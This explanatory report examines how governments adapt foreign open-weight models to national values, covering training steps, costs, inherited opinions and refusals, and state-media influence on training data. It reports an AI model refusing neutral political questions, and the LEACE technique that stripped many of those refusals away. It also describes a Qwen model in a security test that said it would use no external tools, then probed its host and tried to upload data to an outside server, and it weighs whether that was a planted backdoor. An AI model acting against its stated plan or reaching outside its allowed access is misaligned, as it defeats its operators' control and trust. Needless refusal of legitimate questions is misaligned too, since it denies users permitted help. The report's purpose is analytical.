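# Adapting foreign AI models to national values

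## How a national model is built on a foreign one

A national language model is one that a government, or a body it backs, presents as its own and as suited to the country's language and values. A large minority of governments train such a model from scratch. More often, a government downloads a model that a company in the United States, France or China has released publicly, then retrains it on local text and local ideas of what a good answer looks like. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Greece's Krikri are all built on Llama, the model family of the American company Meta. Poland's PLLuM is built on models from the French company Mistral, and K2-Think, a flagship model of the United Arab Emirates, is built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

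A national model built on a foreign one is partly a foreign product, because retraining changes only some of what the original maker put in. How much remains depends on the project's starting point and the steps it takes.

### From download to chatbot

A digital ministry in a country of ten million people might want a public chatbot that answers questions in the national language, on anything from tax forms to the country's history. Its engineers would start by downloading a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces in response to an input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open-weight when these numbers are free to download, use and modify. The open-weight model that the ministry picks is its foreign base model. This could be Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in 2025. Its 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes,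 which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Google publishes two checkpoints of this model (copies of its weights saved during training), and the ministry has to choose between them.

The pretrained checkpoint holds the weights after training on raw text. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training lowers the sum $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Google trained Gemma 3 this way on 14 trillion tokens, including images (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*). The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at conversation. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because many web pages follow one question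 with others.

The instruct checkpoint holds the weights after the maker has also trained the model to answer, refuse and behave. Google trained its version to imitate a large instruct model, then applied reinforcement learning, in which a scoring function rates the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This training rewarded helpfulness, mathematics and code, and discouraged harmful output. Google also removed training examples that contained unsafe answers or misdescribed the model, and added examples of hedging and refusal. When a user asks this checkpoint who it is, it answers that its name is Gemma.

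If the ministry starts from the instruct checkpoint, it gets a model that can already hold a conversation, but it also gets Google's decisions about which requests to refuse, when to hedge and how to handle contested subjects. A Chinese company's instruct checkpoint could likewise include that company's refusals and official positions on Chinese politics. Google's pretrained checkpoint lacks most of this conversational training and the policies that come with it, so the ministry has to supply its own. But Google still shaped that checkpoint by selecting its training text, filtering out some of what it considered unsafe, and training it to match the probabilities that another model gave for the next token.

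Suppose the ministry takes the pretrained checkpoint. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that Qatar did the same for the current version of Fanar, its national Arabic model. The next step is continued pretraining, which uses the same procedure and formula as the original pretraining but applies them to newspapers, books and web pages in the national language. This stage gives the model fluency in that language and knowledge of local facts. Engineers usually mix in English text and adjust the weights in very small steps to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data.

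Post-training covers all later training that shapes behaviour, and it is where the ministry starts to write down values deliberately. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), its staff collect prompts paired with the answers they want, and training makes those answers more probable. (The formula is the one above, but the sum normally runs over the answer alone.) Someone has to decide what the chatbot should say about the royal family, a disputed border or a teenager's question about alcohol. In preference training, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The ministry can use these preferences to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then apply reinforcement learning to train the chatbot towards high scores. Or it can skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs to raise the probability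 of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Writing all this by hand is expensive, so builders often have other models write it. The Fanar team used instruct checkpoints from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral to write or grade training examples, which gives foreign habits a second way in even where the project began from a pretrained checkpoint. A chat vector opens a more direct one. Engineers subtract the maker's pretrained weights from its instruct weights and add the difference to their own:

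$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{local}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}})$$

This is a form of model merging, which combines models with a common ancestor into one by adding or averaging their weights. It gives the merged model chat ability without further training, but may also transfer whatever else the maker taught the original model while training it to chat.

Finally, the ministry adds a wrapper, which is anything that changes the chatbot's answers without changing the model's weights. A system prompt adds standing instructions to every conversation. Retrieval fetches official documents and adds them to the prompt with the question. Routing sends some questions to a different model or answers them with fixed text. A guardrail model, usually a small one, checks prompts and answers and can block them. Fanar's guardrail is itself a retrained Gemma with 4 billion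 weights. A ministry short of time could skip every step between the download and the wrapper, wrap the instruct checkpoint and give it a national name.

### What the adaptation costs

By a standard rule of thumb, training a model takes $C \approx 6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

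The continued pretraining of Fanar covered about 166 billion tokens, by the table in which Abbas and colleagues list its stages. That makes $6 \times 27 \times 10^9 \times 166 \times 10^9 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Google's pretraining of the same 27 billion weights on 14 trillion tokens comes to $2.3 \times 10^{24}$, some 84 times as much. (The Fanar team's abstract speaks of about 120 billion tokens; on that figure the gap is wider still.)

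| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar, continued pretraining | 27 billion | 166 billion | $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Gemma 3 27B, pretraining | 27 billion | 14 trillion | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| A.X K1, pretraining | 33 billion active | 10 trillion | $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ |

The Qatari team estimated that training a competitive model of this size from scratch would take $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ operations, "far exceeding our available compute budget". By the same rule, that is enough to train on roughly 600 billion to 6 trillion tokens. Google trained Gemma on more than twice the larger number, so the estimate looks low if the aim is to match Gemma.

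A.X K1 is a useful check because it is a national model trained from scratch. A consortium led by SK Telecom built it with South Korean government funding. Its specifications appear in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which tracks government-backed AI projects and is published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The model has 519 billion weights but uses only 33 billion for any one token, and only those count in the formula. Pretraining took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. Fanar's continued pretraining took about 75,000 chip-hours on the slightly older H100, or about twelve days on the team's 256 chips. These figures exclude post-training, data collection and salaries, so the saving on a whole project is smaller than the ratio of 84 suggests.

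### Why governments build this way

Developers build on foreign models partly because they lack compute and partly because they lack text in their own language. Arabic has over 400 million speakers but makes up about 0.5% of the web. After years of collecting, the Fanar team had about 410 billion Arabic tokens, some of them machine-translated, while Gemma was trained on 14 trillion tokens. A language with ten million speakers has far less text. A foreign base model brings mathematics, programming and general knowledge learned from other languages. Abbas and colleagues say they build on published weights so they can put their effort into the Arabic and cultural work that no existing model supplies. They chose Gemma because it already handled Arabic passably, processed long texts efficiently and had a permissive licence.

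The ministry could even more easily rent a closed model such as GPT or Claude. But a closed model runs only on its provider's servers, and the records stay there. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organizations that were suing it, a case that opens the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities compel American companies to give access to data, and Chatham House lists this exposure among the reasons middle powers are moving towards open models. Access can also stop. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*.

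Keeping the model's weights on the ministry's own machines addresses all three worries. CNAS finds that most governments understand sovereignty over a model in roughly this way, as the ability to run, modify and govern it at home, whoever first made it.

That control extends only to the copy a state already has. The maker decides whether to release a successor. Alibaba, for example, kept its largest Qwen models closed from late 2025 and returned to open weights at that level only in July 2026. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), more states now train models from scratch because they fear being cut off, even though about two-thirds of the resulting models have fewer than 70 billion weights and all lag far behind the best. Such models are sometimes good enough for the task. The Swiss canton of Ticino retrained Apertus, Switzerland's from-scratch model,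 to translate confidential documents, and the retrained model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

### How common the practice is

The fullest count of national models is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon compiled. It leaves out the United States and China and admits a project only if a government has put in money or resources and declared a national purpose. In the data to January 2026, which Chavez breaks down, there are 139 projects, 50 of them language-model efforts. Forty of the 50 disclose how they were built: 17 from scratch, 19 on an existing open-weight base and 4 both ways. The 23 projects with a base name 36 bases between them, since some use several. Llama accounts for 14 of the 36, Mistral's models for 7, Gemma for 6 and Qwen for 5. (Three more are Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, which is not a chat model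 at all.)

By June 2026 the index had grown to 184 projects, about 63 of them concerned with models. CNAS again found Llama in 14, this time out of 25 projects that name a base. Llama therefore makes up 39% of the bases named and appears in 56% of the projects that name one. The gaps in the index matter more than these shares. With 25 projects naming a base and 21 training from scratch, at least a quarter of the model projects have no known lineage. The index also doesn't record the checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether a model built on Llama started from the weights trained only on raw text or from those Meta had further trained to shape the model's behavior.

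By contrast, developers at large now build mostly on Chinese models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, to see which ones people retrain. The share of new derivative models built on Chinese bases rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen's share alone rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

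Governments have also begun to adopt Chinese models. Qwen appeared in one national project before 2025, then in one new project every quarter of that year, and by mid-2026 CNAS had found Chinese bases in six countries. The index is slower to reflect this shift than Lambert and Brand's data because it counts all projects announced since December 2022, many of them from the period when Llama led everywhere. Lambert and Brand count each month's new uploads, which anyone can make in an evening.

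South Korean developers increasingly build on Chinese models. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, examined 1,845 derivative models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*. Qwen attracted developers with its price, range of sizes and support for 119 languages. The word "services" in the headline is an overstatement, because the study counted uploaded models, many of which were probably experiments. Choi's team also searched roughly 1,900 public code repositories of 36 large Korean companies and found no mention of a Chinese model, according to The Tribune's *Chinese AI powers half of Koreas new models*. However, public code may not show every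 model a company uses. An official at one Korean startup said the company runs its busiest services mainly on Qwen and DeepSeek.

### The Chinese precedent

Chinese developers were once in the same position as these governments. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese laboratories first built "on top of Meta's open-weight Llama model and its architecture", in the words of Meinhardt and colleagues. The phrase covers two kinds of borrowing, and the brief links to an example of each. Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, an open project from 2023, took Llama's weights and continued their pretraining on Chinese text, much as the imagined ministry does. The Beijing startup 01.AI used Llama's architecture (the arrangement of layers and the operations in them) for its Yi models, but trained its own weights from scratch.

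Whatever a model has absorbed from its maker's text and training is stored in its weights, so a developer that borrows only the architecture does not inherit the maker's values. 01.AI has since become a supplier itself, giving direct technical support to AlemLLM, Kazakhstan's national model. CNAS describes AlemLLM as reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese base model.

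## What values a base model carries over

A downloaded model comes with opinions, learned facts, a name for itself, a tendency to refuse certain requests and ways of carrying out tasks. Which of these the ministry gets depends largely on the checkpoint it starts from.

| What the weights carry | Where it mostly enters | In the pretrained checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, and gaps in it | Pretraining | Yes |
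| Default opinions | Pretraining, then strengthened in post-training | Yes, but weak and unsteady |
| Refusals | Post-training | Mostly not |
| Self-description | Post-training | Mostly not |
| Working habits, such as how the model uses tools | Post-training | Mostly not |

The values a base model carries over are tendencies. Web text now contains many chatbot conversations, so a model can pick up some refusals, or even another model's name, before its maker trains it to chat.

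Gaps in a base model's knowledge are hard to fix with fine-tuning. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which supervised fine-tuning taught models a format from few examples but taught them new facts slowly, and models invented more answers as they learned those facts. Câmara founded a Brazilian company that builds its own models, so he has an interest in arguing against retrained ones. If Gemma's training text said little about the country's history, a few thousand questions and answers won't make up for that. The ministry would need continued pretraining or retrieval.

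The weights also come with a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A builder who replaces it has to retrain the layer that reads in the tokens. Câmara counted the tokens that several tokenizers need for the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Hindi takes 5.5 times as many tokens as English with Mistral 7B's tokenizer, 5.2 times with Qwen 2.5's and 3.0 times with DeepSeek-V3's. A ministry working in Hindi would need more computing time for every answer and could fit less text into each prompt.

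### Measuring default opinions

A default opinion is the one a model gives when nobody has told it whose view to take. Researchers usually look for it with questions from the World Values Survey, whose seventh wave put the same questionnaire to 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used a question about how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. In China 52% of people chose 1 and the average was 2.8, while in the United States 39% chose 10 and the average was 6.7. A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times and compare the spread of its answers with a country's.

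The standard measure of the gap is the Wasserstein distance. It is the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn one spread into the other. For a question with $K$ ordered options, the version scaled to run from 0 to 1 is

$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{\text{country}}(k) - F_{\text{model}}(k)\right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or earlier. Take an invented country and model, and a question about the importance of religion with four options:

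| Answer | Country | Model | Country, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Rather important | 25% | 50% | 75% | 60% | 0.15 |
| Not very important | 15% | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0.00 |
| Not at all important | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

The gaps add up to 0.55, so the average answer has to move a little over half a step. Dividing by the longest possible move, three steps, gives $\hat{W} = 0.55/3 \approx 0.18$. The measure takes account of the order of the options, so the distance would have been larger if the model had put its surplus on "not at all important" instead.

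Real gaps can be wider than this. When Czolgowski and Iyasele had the Polish model Bielik answer as American men aged 30 to 49 with a mid-level education, it gave 5 in 90% of its replies, while 37% of the real men in that group had said 10. The distance was 0.365, or more than three steps on the ten-point scale.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models. The answers leaned towards the views of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. *Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) compared a model's answers on psychological tests with those of people around the world, and found them closest to the answers of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The models in both studies are long out of date, so the results matter now mainly because later tests keep reproducing them.

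### Where American, French and Chinese models land

In one of those later tests, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten survey questions to twelve models, including some from all four of the families that governments build on most. They placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a chart political scientists use to compare countries. One axis runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

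| Model | Maker's country | Self-expression | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | no position | no position |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

Every model that the researchers could place landed in the self-expressive half. Llama has no position because it refused two of the ten questions. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B lies much closer to OpenAI's GPT-4o than Google's Gemma does, so the maker's country is a poor guide to where a model ends up. (Two smaller Qwen models were also self-expressive, but so secular that they ran off the top of the chart.)

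Czolgowski and Iyasele found a similar result with a different method. They described 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education, to Gemma 3, Bielik and Qwen 3, and asked the God question for each. None of the three models did best on its home country (Slovakia stood in for Poland, which the survey wave left out). Qwen did worst of all on Chinese people, with an error of 0.436, or nearly four steps on the answer scale. Since half of Chinese respondents choose 1, Qwen almost certainly made its Chinese people far too religious. But the test used only one question, and the Qwen model had 4 billion weights while Gemma had 12 billion, so size may explain some of the difference.

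Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes a study claiming that Chinese models match American culture better than American models do, whether prompted in English or Chinese. The essay attributes this to training methods that Chinese developers adopted from the United States. Shared English web text could also explain it, but nobody outside the companies can check because they keep their training data private. Either way, a government that picks Qwen over Llama to avoid American social attitudes may not succeed.

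Qwen holds information about how countries differ. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured the distance between each pair of 43 countries in the internal activity that their names produce in a model, then compared these distances with those in the World Values Survey. The correlation was 0.52 for Qwen, 0.34 for Llama and 0.28 for Gemma, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Geographic distance alone gives 0.25. Llama and Gemma also exceed 0.5 at other layers, so Qwen's lead may come from the researchers' choice of layer.

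A model can contain fairly accurate information about a country's values without using it in its answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models could often state what share of a group held each opinion, but failed to reproduce those shares when answering as individual members. A developer adapting a model to national values therefore already has some of the knowledge it needs in the weights, and has to change which answers the model gives by default.

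### How far to trust a survey answer

A model's answer often changes when the question changes slightly, yet all these results rely on it staying much the same. In *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024), Ceron and colleagues showed that rephrasing a political question or reordering its answer options can change a model's reply.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much this matters for cultural values. They gave each model 30 versions of the instructions, in three tones, and also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question they then calculated

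$$\text{noise-to-signal} = \frac{\text{spread over repeats} + \text{spread over rewordings}}{\text{spread between models}}$$

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Above 1, a single round of questions isn't enough to reliably distinguish the model from the group average. On the typical question, the ratio was 1.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.10 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.71 for Mistral 7B and 0.25 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing only the tone moved Mistral by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

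Researchers usually deal with unsteady answers by asking each question many more times and averaging the results. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used six phrasings of each political statement, including a negation and a reversal, with twelve sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agrees with everything will agree with both a statement and its opposite, and the two answers cancel out. Unsteady answers then average to a score near zero, which the researchers read as a weak opinion.

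The noise also weakens some claims more than others. It is measured relative to the spread between models, so if all the models cluster in one part of the map, the ratio rises even though their shared position is clear. Nguyen and Ahmad's result is a good reason to distrust a ranking of Llama against Mistral, but a much weaker reason to doubt that both are far from Egypt. The same paper confirms the general lean towards self-expression.

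Averaging can't fix everything, though. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), which tested Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and the European model EuroLLM, notes that the usual measures treat questions as independent. Suppose half a country is religious and opposes abortion, and the other half is not religious and doesn't oppose it. A model that answers each question by coin toss matches the country's split on each question, but half of its pairs of answers are combinations that nobody in the country holds. The paper adds a third measure, which compares how answers to different questions go together.

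Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts also tell the model that it is a human being, often an average one, so the answers may reflect how it portrays an average person more than the advice it would give a citizen. All their prompts were in English, but *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which used 259 questions from the World Values Survey, found that the prompt's language can shift a model's answers significantly towards a particular country's opinions. A ministry that wants to know what a model will tell its citizens should test it in their language, with the kinds of questions they ask.

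### How opinions get into the weights

Testing a finished chatbot can't show whether its pretrained checkpoint already had the same political leaning, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training data. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because their data is public, unlike that of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. They drew a random sample of English documents from each model's pretraining text, between 175,000 and 474,000 per model after filtering, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

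Most of the text was neutral. Only about 5.4% of pretraining documents took a side, and 2.5% of documents in OLMo's post-training data. Among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere:

| Training data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, across the three models | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, DPO | 4.5 |

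The labellers more often mistook left-leaning documents for neutral ones than right-leaning documents, so the true ratios may be higher.

The researchers then compared the leanings of the training data with those of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. They measured the models' leanings using 239 statements from online guides that help European voters choose a party. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo, the correlation was 0.92 between the pretrained checkpoint and its main pretraining data, and 0.96 between the model after supervised fine-tuning and the fine-tuning data. The direction of the model's opinions was therefore mostly set before it was trained to chat.

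The 0.88 figure is weaker evidence that data causes opinions than it seems, because the pretraining datasets agree with each other at 0.96 on the same eight issues. A model would probably match another model's data about as well as its own. Only OLMo has public data for every stage, and an American left-right scale may be a poor measure of politics in Jakarta or Doha. Still, a model could plausibly absorb any kind of slant from its training text, including that of state media.

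Czolgowski and Iyasele summarize an earlier study by Rozado that seems to contradict this result. Rozado found that chat models lean left while pretrained models stay close to neutral, and concluded that fine-tuning creates the lean. But pretrained models follow instructions poorly, so their answers vary and average out near the middle. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues also found only a weak lean in their pretrained models, but it was mostly in the same direction as in the finished models. Both findings would make sense if pretraining gives models a weak lean and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent.

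*Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning set the values that models then kept. Commonly used preference datasets hardly changed those values, because the preferred and rejected answers in them express much the same values. Preference data deliberately built with a wide gap in values between the two answers could override the earlier training.

This makes the pretrained checkpoint the easier starting point for the ministry. It has only a slight bias, and the opinions the model expresses will depend mostly on the example answers it is later trained on, whether the ministry's staff or another chatbot writes them.

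### Refusals by Western models

Refusals are easier to trace to a model's maker, and American companies train them in too. Llama 3.1 8B is missing from the map because it refused to answer whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, under all 30 versions of the instructions. The Saudi and Dutch governments might both want a chatbot that answers these questions, though differently, and a builder who starts from this checkpoint has to train the refusal away first.

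In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested refusals on a larger scale with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or that governments had censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half were prompts sensitive in China, adapted to other countries. A second version of the prompts kept only the topic and asked neutrally whether the model could answer questions about it. The researchers count refusing this version as censorship because little harm remains in the request.

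| Model | Refused the explicit prompt | Refused the neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 20.4% | 7.0% |

These figures are complete refusals as a share of all replies. Yadav and colleagues give a much higher figure for Llama 3.1 8B on the neutral version, 26.7%, and conclude that the model actively censors content with negligible malicious intent. But their calculation leaves out irrelevant and nonsensical replies, which made up 87% of Llama's total. The 26.7% is therefore a share of only the remaining 13%, which is too small and unusual a group of replies to support the conclusion.

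Their other evidence on Llama is better. They used a mathematical technique called LEACE to remove the part of the model's internal representation of each explicit prompt that marks it as political. Refusals fell from 63% to 15%. This suggests that political subject matter itself triggered many of the refusals, although LEACE can also damage a model. A guardrail model from Meta stopped working altogether under the same treatment.

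The two 70B models in the table share their pretraining, because DeepSeek made its version by retraining Llama 3.3 on answers from its own R1 model. After that retraining, refusals of the explicit prompts fell by about seven points, while refusals of the neutral questions rose from 0.9% to 11.8%. Since the pretraining is the same, both changes must come from post-training. A builder who starts from an instruct checkpoint therefore gets the refusals of whoever trained it last, plus any earlier ones that remain.

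How strict a model looks depends on the subject. According to Interconnects, SpeechMap, a public project that tests which controversial requests models will answer, found that models answered 71.3% on average and that xAI's Grok 3 beta answered 96.2%. DeepSeek's chat model was among the most permissive on American political speech, while Chinese models evaded many questions about China. OpenAI's newer models had become more likely to refuse sensitive political prompts. The tested models are now more than a year old, and makers often change their refusal policies.

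### A habit that is not a value

A model also picks up ways of working, particularly when its maker trains it to use tools and carry out tasks by itself. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported that a Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send data to a server in Beijing during a security test. Cohere had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but it then examined the machine it was running on and tried to upload a short test file to a storage server of Alibaba's cloud business (CNA, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*).

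The test environment had no internet connection, so the upload failed. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but calculated that there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling ten million actions a week. Such attempts would weaken the case for running a foreign model domestically.

Cohere, which competes with Qwen and sells models to governments as a "sovereign" alternative, presented the incident as a security concern but said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. According to The Indian Express, outside researchers offered a more mundane explanation. Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if many of those saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned to save files there by default.

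They also objected to Cohere's follow-up test, in which the company typed the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it. Some completions contained Alibaba addresses. This shows which addresses the model has learned, but is weak evidence of how often it would contact them unprompted. Cohere answered that the model had made the original attempt without a partly typed command, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, and published its raw records and a script for repeating the test. One researcher who reviewed the records found that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a way to extract users' data.

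The training explanation fits the evidence better. The file held only placeholder text, and a deliberate channel for stealing data would be little use if it opened once in 100,000 actions during unrelated work. But a model that picked up the habit by accident could still send a real document abroad. A ministry can prevent that by blocking outgoing connections from the machines that run the model.

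## How far continued pretraining changes values

Continued pretraining, in which the ministry trains the model on billions of words in the national language, is its first chance to change the model's opinions. Most of that text only improves the model's grammar and vocabulary, but some of it can also change the model's answers about politics. In one controlled experiment, a few thousand passages of government-written news were enough to change those answers, though the researchers mixed in no other text. How much of the change citizens see also depends on how the ministry then trains the model to chat.

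### Choosing the text

The choice of training text can directly change a model's values. Training makes the model more likely to produce the next word of each document, so if the country's newspapers usually follow the ruling party's name with praise, the model will likely do the same. Football reports and recipes teach the same grammar without the political content.

Few governments have enough edited text of their own, so model builders filter web crawls, which are automatic downloads of billions of web pages. These crawls contain a good deal of government writing. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracts 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a public collection of crawled pages. In several languages with little other text online, state media makes up a substantial share of the FineWeb data, up to 17.8% for Uyghur.

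A ministry that deleted every page from a list of state outlets from its training data would probably still miss most copies of their articles. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, another public training collection, for long overlaps with two sets of texts: about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the official ideology. About 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site.

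Two research assistants checked pairs just above the researchers' cut-off and judged 86% and 95% of them to involve copying, though some matches could be stock phrases that any official would use. A builder who wants to know how much government text a corpus holds therefore has to search for the wording as well as the web address.

### Vocabulary, replay and learning rate

Next the ministry may extend the vocabulary, adding whole local words to the tokenizer so that it no longer cuts them into fragments. Each token has a row of numbers in the model's input layer, so a new token needs a new row. Builders often start it at the average of the rows for the $k$ fragments it replaces:

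$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

The output layer needs a matching entry, and continued pretraining then adjusts both.

Adding local-language tokens to a foreign model's vocabulary reduces the number of tokens needed for local text, but it adds no opinions. By Câmara's count, Portuguese takes 1.45 times as many tokens as English with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, but only 0.64 times as many with the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model whose vocabulary comes from Portuguese text. Both figures are relative to English under the same tokenizer, so part of the drop may only reflect Tucano splitting English into more tokens. A new token for "marriage" starts with what the foreign model had already learned about the word's fragments, and only training on local text can change that.

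Replay means mixing in text like that of the original pretraining, usually English web pages and code, to limit forgetting. If replay makes up a share $\rho$ of the training text, the run lowers

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{local}} + \rho\,L_{\text{old}}$$

where each $L$ is the average prediction error on that kind of text. Replay helps the model keep its mathematics and its English. It also tends to preserve the old opinions, because the old text contains both.

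Meta and Google keep the training text of Llama and Gemma private, so builders can't replay it and use public collections instead. The choice of collection may matter little for politics. OLMo 3's makers, who publish their data, used 90% of its pretraining computation on a broad web collection and the rest on one filtered more strictly for quality. The filtering hardly changed the political balance. Ceron and colleagues found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the broad collection and 1.66 in the filtered one.

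The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far each training step moves the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L$$

The training text determines the direction of each step through the gradient $\nabla L$, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step's length. A higher rate moves the model further from its base in both language and opinions, so no rate improves its Indonesian without also changing its political opinions.

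As Waight and colleagues point out, examples late in a training run probably influence the weights more than early ones, because later training partly overwrites earlier training. A ministry that puts its official history textbooks last could give them influence out of proportion to their length, unless the learning rate has fallen almost to zero by then.

### An experiment with state-scripted news

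To measure what such text does, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an American model from 2023. They chose it partly because its original training included very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with a different kind of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from the state-controlled press, similar in broad topic, year and length
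- ordinary web pages from CulturaX of similar length, after removing anything that resembled the state text.

The researchers used LoRA, a cheap training method that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so together they hold few numbers. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has about 26 million weights, while its correction has about 330,000 in the researchers' main setting. The main results barely changed when they made the corrections a quarter of that size.

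The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then gave every copy, and an unmodified Llama 2, the same brief chat training on 6,706 mostly English instructions and answers. They asked the models 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with the unmodified model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the copy's answer about half the time.

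After 6,400 scripted examples, the retrained model won almost 80% of the comparisons, or about 115 of the 144. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. For the copies with 64,000 examples, the researchers give sample answers, shortened here:

| Extra Chinese text | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections in China fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
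| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, and the system is multi-party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but the government may influence results |
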